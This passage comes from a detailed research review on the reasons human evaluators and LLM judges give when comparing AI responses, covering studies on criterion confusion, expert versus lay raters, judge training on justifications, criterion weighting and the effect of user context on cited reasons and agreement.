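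In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) saw evaluators make a similar substitution when the criteria were separate. Three academic researchers evaluated responses from four chatbots over three rounds. In the first round, the form showed each criterion's name and a question about it, and the evaluators gave a score from 1 to 5 with an explanation. In the second, the form showed only the questions. In the third, the evaluators reported errors with yes-or-no answers instead of giving scores. Two other members of the team then compared the evaluators' comments with the criteria they were supposed to apply.

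In the first round, the evaluators sometimes took correctness to mean depth, bias or consistency. They also confused relevance with depth and with agreement. Hiding the names of the criteria didn't end the confusion, and in the second round some evaluators took correctness to mean being up to date.

The evaluators' comments show a strong preference for longer responses. One evaluator complained that "the data is not fully justified as the response is too brief", although the analysts considered that response clear and complete. When the chatbot was asked which public health problem had marred the 2024 Olympics, an evaluator faulted it for naming only one. The evaluators tended to treat a large number of references as a sign of credibility, even when the references were poor or the links didn't work.

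Evaluators sometimes gave a high score alongside a negative comment. They could also disagree about the same response. When a chatbot planned a journey without giving a train timetable, one evaluator cited the omission and gave the lowest score for relevance. A second cited it too but gave a middling score, and the third gave full marks without comment.

The study is small, and Oliveira and colleagues list the confusions without counting how often each occurred. The analysts also had to infer what an evaluator meant from a short remark, and they may have seen confusion where the evaluator had a sensible point. For example, an answer that leaves out an important exception can be both too shallow and incorrect. The study is still a useful warning about coding, because a researcher who relied on the form's labels would record a judgement about correctness when the evaluator's comment was about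 detail.

### Evaluators with no ranking to follow

Stray and colleagues' survey on political issues did not tell participants which criteria to prioritize. Each participant read one response on each of four issues and commented on what they liked or disliked. The researchers looked at the comments of people who rated a response very high or very low. The model that coded these comments probably assigned too many reasons to them, so the order of the reasons is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The table covers the chatbots' default responses.

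| Theme | Praise, among those who liked the response | Complaint, among those who disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | clear and concise: 82% | unclear or incoherent: 10% |
| Tone | respectful and neutral: 75% | inappropriate: 17% |
| Balance | presents both sides: 29% | one-sided: 49% |
| Nuance | acknowledges complexity: 30% | oversimplified: 43% |
| Facts | accurate and trustworthy: 24% | inaccurate: 6% |
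| Evidence | cites support: 10% | lacks support: 10% |

People mostly praised how the responses were written and complained about their content. This is probably because current chatbots nearly always write clearly, so people can call almost any response they like "clear and concise" but rarely find fault with the writing.

Clarity would be a less useful reason in a pairwise comparison, because both responses would usually be clear. The share of surface reasons therefore depends on whether evaluators see one response or two, and on whether they are praising or criticising. This is another reason the 82% here is hard to compare with anything in the NVIDIA datasets.

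Factual accuracy ranks surprisingly low in both columns. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values, such as whether abortion should be legal, so there were fewer facts to check. But the NVIDIA evaluators had instructions to search the internet when unsure of a fact.

Among participants who liked a default response, 24% praised it for agreeing with their own opinions. The share was 36% for responses written from one side of the debate. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 0.3% of justifications mentioned agreement with opinions stated in the prompt. The two measures aren't equivalent, since one concerns the evaluator's opinions and the other the user's. But paid evaluators have little reason to mention either when they judge responses to a stranger's question about a topic like photosynthesis.

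One participant rejected a response for presenting both sides of the debate on school vouchers, because they thought there was only one side. Someone else could have praised the response for that balance.

The responses evaluators compare also limit the reasons they can give. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, a model was told to write several responses at once that represented diverse values. Evaluators chose among four responses and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. One preferred a response for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at different speeds. Evaluators can only give a reason like that if the responses differ in outlook, and responses sampled independently from chatbots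 often don't.

At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in this dataset. It may therefore be useful for checking whether people who choose the same response have the same reasons, and whether people who disagree apply different criteria or weigh the same criteria differently.

### Experts and lay evaluators

The STEM evaluators in HelpSteer3-Preference had relevant degrees and cited correctness more often than the general evaluators did. This could be because of their expertise or because the two groups judged different questions. To tell which, both groups would have to judge the same responses.

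*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares how expert and general readers judged literary prose, but its results cover their verdicts rather than coded reasons. The 28 experts had graduate training in creative writing, and the 516 general readers were college-educated. Both groups compared pairs of short passages in the style of well-known authors, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, without knowing which was which.

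When the model worked from a prompt and a few examples, the experts strongly preferred the quality of the human writing (odds ratio 0.13, where a figure below 1 favours the human text). General readers preferred the AI text (odds ratio 1.82). The experts also agreed with one another far more about writing quality (kappa 0.41) than the general readers did (kappa 0.08, barely better than chance).

Experts and general readers seem to differ partly because experts are more sensitive to the habits of AI prose. The more confidently a detection program classed a passage as machine-written, the less likely experts were to choose it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers showed no such aversion. An expert may therefore object to something, such as clichés, that most lay readers would not notice or mind.

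Experts didn't always prefer the human writers. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, both experts and general readers preferred the AI text. The predicted chance of choosing it for quality was 58% for experts and 70% for general readers. The experts had evidently objected to features of the earlier AI passages that were no longer present after this training.

The very low agreement among general readers also makes a tally of their reasons harder to interpret. If 40% of them cite vivid language, they may have chosen opposite passages, each finding their own choice vivid. The same 40% among experts who agree on the winner would be better evidence about the passage itself.

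Evaluators' expertise has to match the task, however. Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators were all academics, but they still rewarded length and long lists of references. In the third round, a chatbot correctly stated that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, but then listed changes as if there were something to compare, and none of the three evaluators objected.

### Do the reasons help to train a judge?

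If justifications contain useful information beyond the verdict, a judge trained on them might outperform one trained on verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues tested this with HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained one copy of the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write a justification like the evaluators' and then name the better response, and another copy only to name the better response. They then evaluated both on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs with a known right choice.

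| RewardBench category | Trained on justifications | Trained on the choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.4 | 96.1 |
| Chat-Hard | 82.2 | 80.0 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 93.1 |
| Reasoning | 84.9 | 90.9 |
| Overall | 88.1 | 90.0 |

The judge that learned to give reasons did slightly worse overall, mostly because of the reasoning category, which consists of maths and code. HelpSteer2-Preference left out coding prompts. The justifications helped in Chat-Hard, where the judge must tell a great general answer from a good one. Wang and colleagues consider this the category closest to what they collected the data for.

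More justifications also helped. With only one per pair instead of up to three, the overall score fell to 86.1 and the Chat-Hard score fell from 82.2 to 71.7, which suggests that the reasons have some value.

Wang and colleagues suspect that a model learns why one response is better more effectively by working it out itself than by following human explanations. A more mundane possibility is that a model trained to reproduce a whole paragraph mostly learns the phrasing, and only a little about the choice at the end. Either could be true even if every evaluator had reported their reasons accurately. Wang and colleagues also caution that the dataset was small and the justifications were free-form, and that more structured justifications might give a different result.

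By 2025, the best models were scoring above 95 on RewardBench, and Wang and colleagues had stopped using it. One of its flaws is that the right answers to maths problems appear in a special box and the wrong ones after a heading, so a judge can pick the right answer by its format. Maths is part of the reasoning category, where the gap between the two judges was widest.

HelpSteer3-Preference used reinforcement learning to train judges that write a critique before scoring. The best of these reached 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, two difficult benchmarks, compared with 82.4% and 73.7% for the best conventional judges trained on the same dataset. The method needed a starting model that already reasoned well. With an ordinary chat model, the JudgeBench score was only 53.4%. The training rewarded the judges for matching human scores and verdicts, but did not specify what reasons their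 critiques should give.

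## What LLM judges say they judge by, and how it differs from people

LLM judges use wording from their prompts, as human evaluators do from their guidelines and rating forms. An LLM judge's output depends on all the text before it, including the developer's instructions, so the judge is more likely to cite a criterion that those instructions name.

LLM judges that label messages as harmful or harmless often output only the label, without reasons. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) had a second model suggest reasons for each label. A tool called LIME then identified the words that most affected the judge's decision, and another model discarded any reason those words did not support. One judge labelled "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. The judge gave no reasons, but the method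 produced "cutting off heads" as a reason for the label and the cooking context as a reason against it. Gajcin and colleagues warn that a judge's own explanations can sound persuasive without having any causal link to its decision.

### How the prompt supplies the words

The table shows two invented prompts for the coffee responses, with the kind of reason each invites.

| | Open prompt | Prompt that lists criteria |
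|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Which response is better? Briefly explain why." | "Compare the responses for accuracy, depth and detail. Which is better, and why?" |
| A judge that prefers Response A | "It is quick to read and gives a clear daily amount." | "It is accurate and gives more specific detail, including a daily amount." |
| A judge that prefers Response B | "It warns people with high blood pressure." | "It is more accurate, goes into more depth and gives more detail about the risks." |

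With the open prompt, the judge can name whatever stands out, including the layout. With the list, it will probably discuss accuracy, depth and detail whichever response it prefers, and it may omit ease of reading even if that affected the verdict. A researcher who coded both sets of reasons would find more content criteria with the list, though the verdicts might be identical. The open prompt also influences the reasons, because a model without a list uses phrases it picked up in training.

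Evaluators' justifications can reflect the wording of their prompts. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared how software engineers and LLMs choose between two programs that solve the same problem. Both groups received a short explanation of the quality on which the programs differed. The preliminary survey defined "complexity" as the balance between computing resources and running time. Two of the five GPT-5 justifications in the paper refer to the "time/resources tradeoff". One engineer wrote about "wasting time and resources", so the explanation may have influenced people too.

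*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tried to make an LLM judge of computer code agree with people more often. The paper asked a model to work out from examples what people care about that the judge misses. The prompt included a sample finding: "humans prioritize visual correctness over code structure for web tasks when screenshots diverge". The first finding the model returned was that humans put design and "visual correctness over code structure and efficiency when screenshots diverge from code". This may be true of the people who voted, but the model might have written something similar whatever the examples showed.

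Giving a judge a list of criteria can also lead it to cite reasons that have no basis. In Li and colleagues' method, a model writes criteria for each task, and a judge then picks the better program on each one. One criterion was whether the user could change the number of steps while the program was running. Neither program fully allowed this, but the judge still chose one with high confidence, although it could have called a tie.

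None of these studies gave one judge the same pairs with and without a list of criteria and then coded its reasons, so they don't show how much wording affects those reasons.

### Citing different criteria

The reasons given by a person and an LLM judge can differ in three ways, which may occur together. They may cite different criteria, as when the person comparing the coffee responses cites the missing warning and the judge cites the bullet points. They may cite the same criteria but weight them differently, as when both mention the warning and the bullet points but disagree about which matters more. They may also use the same word for different things. Both might call their choice "accurate", the person because the claim about caffeine is true and the judge because the response gives an exact number of cups. A tally of criteria would count them as agreeing.

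Mokhova and colleagues compared written reasons from people and LLMs. The programs in each of their 2,944 Python pairs differed mainly in one quality: the number of comments, the division into small functions, readability, or complexity. The researchers recruited 73 engineers, and three rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B). The researchers asked for reasons only where an engineer had a slight preference, and collected them from 26 engineers on 514 code snippets. They then read 20 random pairs that differed in complexity and on which at least one engineer disagreed with gpt-5-mini.

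GPT-5 sometimes relied on other qualities, such as readability, comments or the use of a particular library, and sometimes assumed a context that the problem did not mention. The paper gives no counts for either. In one pair, both programs found the greatest common divisor of two numbers. An engineer slightly preferred the faster program because the other would slow down badly on large inputs. GPT-5 strongly preferred the slower one because it was short and easy to read, and argued that typical inputs would be small.

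Another problem asked for a program that chooses the most valuable items within a weight limit and returns both their total value and the items themselves. An engineer slightly preferred the faster program. GPT-5 strongly preferred the slower one, partly because only that one returned the items. Completeness was a fair criterion to cite, since the problem asked for the items, but Mokhova and colleagues treat this as a departure from judging complexity. People also departed from it, including one engineer who based a preference mainly on the comments in the code.

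These examples are weaker evidence of a gap between people and GPT-5 than they appear. In all five examples in the paper, GPT-5 chose the same side as at least two of the three engineers. In three of them, the only written human reason comes from the engineer who disagreed, because the researchers did not ask for reasons from engineers with a clear preference.

People and LLM judges may also notice different faults. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on 810 health questions that data workers in India had written in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Twenty-three native speakers and two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rated the responses for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on each criterion and gave reasons, which the people recorded as voice notes. Hamna and colleagues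 report that people strongly penalised missing information, factual errors (even subtle ones) and poor language in the responses, which the LLM judges tended to overlook.

The researchers did not report how many reasons fell into each category, so most of the published evidence is in the scores. The two LLM judges gave almost everything close to full marks. Relative to their average, people's scores varied about four times as much as the LLMs' scores did. The correlation between people's scores and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.09 for helpfulness to 0.16 for accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two LLM judges' accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.37.

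The uniform scores partly explain the low correlations, since a judge that says "yes" to nearly everything can't closely match the variation in people's ratings. The correlations also treat the people as a single evaluator, so they don't show how well people agreed with one another. The data workers were not medical experts and told the researchers that accuracy was hard to assess, so some of the errors they penalised may not have been errors.

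The instructions also differed. People had examples of what "yes", "somewhat" and "no" meant for each criterion, while the judges' prompt had only a one-line question for each. For pairwise comparisons, people got no guidance on what makes a response good and could explain their choice at length. The judges got a list of criteria, including safety, and had to explain their choice in at most 40 words. A judge that didn't mention a clumsy phrase in Malayalam may have missed it or had no room for it. Newer judges may also handle these languages better than GPT-4o did.

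More recent LLM judges seem stricter than people in at least one field, data analysis. On the website behind *DSArena* (2026), users upload data, receive two AI analyses and vote for the better one. They can also tick reasons from a short list. Of the 1,751 votes with reasons, 60.9% cited completeness, 48.5% accuracy and 31.8% better charts. Claude Sonnet 5.5, MiMo V2.6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna also judged 500 of the comparisons. In their explanations, they stressed validation checks, uncertainty estimates and whether the statistics supported the conclusions. In one case, two judges favoured a report that did not treat a non-significant result as evidence of equivalence.

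The users' list of reasons had no option for statistical rigour, so someone who cared about uncertainty estimates could only tick something like "More accurate" or "Other". The two sets of reasons would therefore have looked different even if users and judges had noticed the same things. Many users may also have lacked the training to spot a statistical mistake, whereas an LLM judge can check every report for common ones.

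Lack of access to evidence can also limit the reasons an evaluator can give. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that people and LLM judges respond similarly to citations in some datasets but not in others, where they can differ, for example, in how they penalise inconsistent citations. Unlike a person, a judge without a search tool can't open the cited source, so it has little basis for saying that the source doesn't support a claim.

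### Weighing the same criteria differently

Justifications rarely say how much each criterion counted. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, estimated the weights from verdicts instead. They had 21 LLM judges choose between the responses in 50,013 pairs. Separately, they asked each judge which response had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, correctness or specificity. They then found the weights that best predicted each judge's choices:

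probability of choosing A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which response the judge thought had more of a given quality, and w is the weight of that quality. The constant b captures any general lean towards A or B, and the function σ turns the total into a probability. A large weight means that the quality predicts the judge's choice well, not that the judge performs this calculation internally.

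Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual qualities, such as which response was more specific. In one example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two responses about home workouts. All 19 found the same response more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer about insight found the other more insightful. They seem to have disagreed about whether specificity or insight mattered more.

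The weights differed considerably between judges. Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness. These differences are unlikely to be noise, because each judge's weights stayed much the same when Cao and colleagues estimated them from different halves of the data.

The 85.9% figure is probably somewhat too high. It excludes two judges that strongly favoured one position, and it counts a comparison only if both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. This removes many of the closest comparisons. A small test with people showed a similar pattern. Seven raters agreed on 92.3% of the individual qualities but only 62.1% of the overall choices. The test covered just 23 hand-picked cases and did not estimate how much weight people gave each quality, so it can't show whether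 people weigh the qualities differently from LLMs.

*DSArena* compares users and judges more directly. In 37 of the 500 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the report the judges considered more correct in 40.5% of these cases, while the three judges chose it in 67.6% to 78.4%. This suggests that users gave more weight to presentation, but some may instead have disagreed with the judges about which report was more correct, perhaps because they knew the data better. With only 37 cases, the percentages are also rough.

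Two evaluators can choose the same response and cite the same criterion, yet give it different weight. In a second pair of programs for finding the greatest common divisor, an engineer and GPT-5 both chose the simpler one and argued that the other did unnecessary work. The engineer's preference was slight, but GPT-5's was as strong as the scale allowed. Someone coding these justifications by criterion would record the same one for both and miss that difference.

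Naming criteria in a prompt doesn't determine how much weight a judge gives each one. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a list of the six qualities that carried the most weight in predicting a dataset's reference verdicts. One judge, Qwen3.5-4B, then agreed with those verdicts more often, but the weights it gave to different qualities moved further from the ones that best predicted the verdicts. A developer who adds a list of criteria may therefore get better verdicts, and justifications that use the expected words, from a judge that doesn't weigh the criteria as intended.

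### Using the same word for different things

Mokhova and colleagues give an example in which an engineer and GPT-5 compared two programs that sort lists. One used merge sort, which is normally fast, and the other used bubble sort, which is simpler but usually much slower. The engineer slightly preferred the merge sort and called it more efficient for larger lists. GPT-5 strongly preferred the bubble sort and called this merge sort inefficient, because it kept copying lists and removing items from the front. Both described their own choice as "predictable".

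Someone coding these justifications would record efficiency as the criterion for both, but the engineer's was about how merge sort performs in general, and GPT-5's was about how this program performs on short lists. Mokhova and colleagues classify GPT-5's answer as brittle reasoning. GPT-5 is right that the copying is wasteful, but the merge sort would still be far faster on a long, jumbled list.

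Uses of the word "correctness" can differ even more. Li and colleagues describe two programs meant to draw Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell is on or off depending on three neighbouring cells in the row above. A plain judge chose Program A because it was simpler and had no colour codes. Their improved judge chose Program B, partly for correctness, which here referred to B's consistent treatment of the cells at the edges.

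Program A has a much worse fault. Its code gives the wrong result for three of the eight possible combinations of cells, so it prints a single diagonal line instead of the irregular triangle that Rule 30 produces. The researchers don't mention this fault in their account of the plain judge's reasons or in the five criteria they list for the improved judge. The improved judge picked the program that works, and its reason would count as correctness in a tally, but that reason was a minor one.

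Judges often disagree about which response is accurate. When two judges in Cao and colleagues' study chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time. They agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. So two judges who both cite accuracy may well be praising opposite responses.

People and LLM judges can differ even more over broad words such as "helpful". In the health study, the correlation between people's helpfulness scores and Sarvam-M's was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hamna and colleagues suggest that people and LLM judges assess helpfulness in fundamentally different ways. That is plausible, but the judges also gave near-perfect scores, which would have lowered the correlation too.

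### Criteria written by models and by experts

If the prompt supplies much of a judge's vocabulary, it matters who writes the criteria. Li and colleagues tested model-written criteria on 3,785 code comparisons, with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge. The judge could choose either program or call a tie. Always choosing the first program would have matched 45% of the human votes.

| How the judge reached its verdict | Agreement with human votes |
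|---|---|
| One overall comparison | 60.4% |
| Model-written criteria, each program scored separately (best of five existing methods) | 55.0% |
| Model-written criteria, the two programs compared on each | 61.8% |
| One overall comparison, with guidance on what people prefer | 64.4% |
| The full method, with criteria and guidance | 66.3% |

Model-written criteria made the judge worse when it scored each program separately, and only slightly better when it compared two programs directly. One likely reason is that two programs can both satisfy a criterion even when one satisfies it much better, and separate scores don't reflect that difference.

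The guidance helped more. Li and colleagues produced it by comparing the judge's reasons with what they call "human rationales", but a model wrote these. People had only voted, overall and on aspects such as correctness, efficiency and visual design. The model was given these votes and wrote a paragraph on why each person had probably voted that way. Models can write a plausible paragraph for almost any vote, so the rationales aren't evidence of what the voters would have said.

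The votes were real, and the researchers tested the guidance on votes they had not used to write it. The higher agreement therefore shows that the guidance helps predict what people choose, but not that it describes their reasons, since a simple reminder to look at the screenshots might have a similar effect. Some of the guidance is clearly filler, such as the advice to measure accuracy for diagrams partly by whether the solution "ensures smooth animations".

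Hamna and colleagues started with experts instead, interviewing representatives of five Indian health organisations about what makes a chatbot's response good. The organisations wanted chatbots to ask for missing details, to reassure people without prescribing, and to consider the user's family and social circumstances. The researchers condensed this advice into the four criteria on the rating form, so that non-experts could apply them to single responses. These criteria are so general that a model could easily have written them. Human evaluators could draw on their own experience to fill in some of the missing detail, but the LLM judges had little more than the list.

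*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why judges fall short of human raters on rating scales. The raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria leave out. The researchers call this explanation exploratory because they inferred the conventions from the judges' errors. If it is right, an expert's criteria will help a judge only as far as the expert writes down what they normally take for granted.

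Neither *CriterAlign* nor the health study compares expert-written and model-written criteria on the same responses. A fair test would give the same judge each set of criteria in turn, then compare its verdicts and reasons with people's. The two sets would need to be about equally long and specific, because ten detailed criteria could outperform four vague ones regardless of who wrote them.

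## How user context changes the criteria evaluators cite

Even with a good list of criteria, an evaluator has to guess what the user needs if the query doesn't reveal it. Take two explanations of how vaccines work, Response A in everyday language and Response B in technical terms. Suppose 60% of the people who ask are beginners, who prefer A with probability 0.8, and 40% are experts, who prefer A with probability 0.2. If evaluators imagine users in these proportions, the share of verdicts for A will be:

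0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

Response A wins 56% of the time, so the two responses look almost equally good, although each group has a strong preference. Some evaluators will praise A for being easy to follow, and others will fault it for leaving out the mechanism. A researcher who codes these justifications will find a disagreement between clarity and completeness, when the evaluators actually disagree about who the user is.

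*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) formalises this argument. It borrows a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Many comparisons of AI responses, perhaps most, call for non-basic judgements. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

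In their model, each response has a utility for each kind of user. Write Δ(z) for the utility of A minus the utility of B when the context is z. The probability that such a user prefers A is σ(Δ(z)), where σ again turns a score into a probability. The query x only partly reveals the context, so the overall difference is an average over the possible contexts:

Δ(x) = Σ p(z | x) Δ(z)

A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a Δ of 1.39, and 0.2 to −1.39. The average for the vaccine example is 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.28, which gives A a probability of 57%, almost the same as the share of votes.

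Averaging utilities and counting votes can give opposite results when a minority has more at stake. Suppose 70% of users prefer recipe A to recipe B with probability 0.8, and the other 30% have an allergy and prefer A with probability 0.01. Recipe A gets 56% of the votes, but recipe B has the higher average utility, because the average difference (A minus B) is 0.7 × 1.39 − 0.3 × 4.60 = −0.41. Pitis and colleagues point out that standard preference training amounts to a kind of vote count, which can serve some groups badly.

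They also show that the error in an estimate of Δ(x) has two sources. With hats marking the estimates:

|Δ(x) − Δ̂(x)| ≤ Σ p(z | x) |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|

The first sum measures mistakes about what each kind of user prefers. The second measures mistakes about who the users are, which count for more when the preference is strong. If an evaluator knows exactly what beginners and experts like but thinks only 30% of users are beginners, the first sum is zero and the second is 1.39 × 0.3 + 1.39 × 0.3 = 0.83. The estimated difference is −0.55 instead of 0.28, so the evaluator picks B. Telling the evaluator who the user is removes this error.

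Context can also be so specific that it leaves evaluators little to judge. Pitis and colleagues note the extreme case, in which the context simply names the preferred response. In their experiments, models predicted preferences best from specific criteria, less well from a description of the user's situation, and worst from a general user profile. So when context makes evaluators agree, part of the reason may be that it nearly determines the verdict.

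One dataset tests whether models use context with over 20,000 examples, in which every context has an alternative that reverses the preference. For a prompt requesting an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context favours nutritional and historical facts, and the other favours the economic impact on the food industry. A model that ignored the context could do no better than guess. Models from 2024 benefited from context but sometimes failed to take it fully into account. These tests scored verdicts, so they don't show whether context changes the reasons evaluators give.

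### The main experiment

Malaviya and colleagues studied the reasons evaluators give for their judgements. They began with 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models, including Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on responses. GPT-4o labelled 76% of the queries open-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete and 2% ambiguous, with some queries getting several labels. The 76% probably overstates how many queries need more context, because an open-ended query such as "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" can have a decent general answer. On a stricter measure, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all agreed that 1,881 of the queries (53%) needed more context.

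The same models wrote the context as follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For a user making pumpkin pie for the first time, the questions cover dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question, choosing answers that were consistent with each other. Each query had 9.3 questions on average. When 251 people checked the contexts for 154 of the queries, they found about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. A typical context therefore had about two questions that most people considered unimportant.

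The experiment had three settings.

| Setting | Models see the context when responding | Evaluators see the context |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | no |
| Fixed responses | no | yes |
| Adapted responses | yes | yes |

Malaviya and colleagues compared three pairs of models that were neighbours on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at the time: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large. Five LLM judges evaluated each pair, and no model judged its own responses. Three people also judged each of 100 comparisons per pair in each setting, for a total of 2,700 human ratings. The human evaluators were crowdworkers on Prolific, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, and could skip queries on unfamiliar topics.

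GPT-4o then classified the justifications as based on surface or content criteria. The share based on surface criteria was 5 to 7 percentage points lower when evaluators had context. Malaviya and colleagues chart the results for people and LLM judges separately, but they don't state in the text how large the difference was for each group.

Among human evaluators, a fall of this size is only slightly larger than chance could produce. Each setting had 900 human justifications. If about 30% were based on surface criteria, the margin of error for the difference between two settings would be about four points. The true margin is probably wider, because three people judged each comparison and their reasons are likely to be similar. Malaviya and colleagues tested the changes in agreement for statistical significance but report no such test for the criteria.

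The training may have made the difference smaller. Every human evaluator first practised on examples both with and without context, so those who later worked without context had already seen what a user's requirements look like and may have kept such requirements in mind.

Malaviya and colleagues don't report checking GPT-4o's labels against human coders, and they don't specify whether a justification could receive both labels. In a 2025 summary, they say they analysed the justifications for over 2,700 judgements. That is close to the number of human ratings alone, so it is unclear how many justifications from LLM judges they coded.

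### The context came with new instructions

The evaluators with context also received different instructions, which could have changed their reasons whatever the context contained.

| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges: how to choose | say which response is better | check each requirement, then choose the response that meets more of them and is most relevant and complete |
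| LLM judges: justification | brief | brief, and must mention which aspects of the context the chosen response handled better |
| People: before choosing | no extra task | mark whether each response meets each requirement |
| People: justification | free text | free text |

The instructions Malaviya and colleagues gave LLM judges with the context require them to cite context adherence, a content criterion. They also name two other content criteria, relevance and completeness, but no surface criteria. Since LLM judges tend to reuse the wording of their prompts, the share of surface reasons would probably fall even if knowing about the user did not change how they judged.

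The human results are better evidence, because nobody told people to mention the context in their justifications. But before writing anything, they had to check two responses against about nine requirements, which made nearly 19 checks. Someone who has just marked that a recipe isn't gluten-free will probably mention it, much as the NVIDIA evaluators may have repeated the wording of their tick-boxes.

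To separate the two effects, a researcher could give some LLM judges the context with the original open prompt, and give others the longer prompt with an irrelevant context. If surface reasons became less common only with the informative context, the information would be responsible. If they also became less common with the irrelevant context, the instructions would be at least partly responsible. For human evaluators, showing half of them the context without the checks would be enough.

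Relabelling may also explain some of the fall. Some follow-up questions ask about length, format or tone. Once the user has asked for one paragraph, a remark about length can count as context adherence and move to the content family. An evaluator without context may have chosen the same response for the same reason. Recounting without the queries whose context includes a presentation requirement would show how much of the fall comes from relabelling.

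### How the surface share can fall when no surface reason disappears

Context gives evaluators something new to write about, and the extra reasons lower the percentage for everything else. The numbers below are invented.

| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Surface reasons | 30 | 30 |
| Content reasons unrelated to the context | 70 | 70 |
| Reasons about the context | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 125 |
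| Surface share | 30% | 24% |

The surface share falls by six points, in the middle of the range that Malaviya and colleagues report, even though the evaluators still gave all the same surface reasons. With the same starting share of 30%, 20 to 30 extra reasons per hundred would lower the share by about five to seven points. That isn't many, since an LLM judge that normally gave three reasons and added one about the context, as the prompt required, would add 33 per hundred.

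This calculation counts individual reasons, but Malaviya and colleagues describe the share of justifications "based on surface-level criteria", which suggests that GPT-4o put each justification in a single category. If so, the same problem can arise in another way. "The steps are easy to read" would count as a surface justification, but "The steps are easy to read, and they suit a beginner" could count as content, even though the evaluator still cites the surface reason.

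If GPT-4o could instead give a justification both labels, a justification that added a content reason would keep its surface label. A fall in surface labels would then mean that fewer evaluators mentioned presentation at all, which would be stronger evidence that context makes evaluators rely less on surface criteria. Even then, evaluators who must be brief might leave out a remark about layout to make room for one about the user.

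The simplest check is to report the average number of surface reasons per justification. In the example above, this number stays the same. If it fell in the real data, at least some surface reasons would have disappeared. Researchers could also report the share of surface reasons after excluding reasons about the context, which would be 30% in both columns.

### Do evaluators agree more?

Context should also make evaluators agree more often, because they no longer each imagine a different user. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of evaluators who gave the most common verdict, averaged over all comparisons. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the standard setting.

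| Models compared | Evaluators | Standard | Fixed responses | Adapted responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | people | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| | LLM judges | 68.0% | 78.3%* | 74.5%* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | people | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7%* |
| | LLM judges | 64.0% | 74.6%* | 74.9%* |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | people | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| | LLM judges | 73.2% | 81.0%* | 75.9%* |

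Agreement rose in every case. All six increases were significant for LLM judges, but only one was significant for people. The human sample was much smaller, which may explain some of the difference.

The human percentages are also less impressive than they look, because when three people choose between two responses, at least two must agree. If all three guessed, they would all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, for an average agreement of 75%. Allowing ties lowers this average, to 63% if guessers chose all three options equally often. So the people without context agreed about as often as guessers would, and those with context agreed only slightly more often, if at all. Five LLM judges who guessed and never called a tie would average 69%, and the LLM judges with context were clearly above that.

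Malaviya and colleagues also report that people agreed 77% to 83% of the time when one response met more of the requirements than the other. The baseline figures in the published table (68.0%, 64.0% and 73.2%) are the LLM judges' results in the standard setting, not the human ones. An earlier version of the paper gives the same human percentages without a baseline, so only the baseline seems to be wrong. With the human baseline, the gains are 11 to 13 points rather than 9 to 15.

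The corrected gains still don't measure the effect of context, because the figure without context covers all pairs of responses, while the figure with context excludes pairs in which both responses met the same number of requirements. People might have agreed more often on the remaining pairs even without context. Testing this would require comparing agreement on the same pairs with and without context.

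### When the responses stay the same

The verdicts also changed. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, in the order the models are named. The remaining comparisons were ties.

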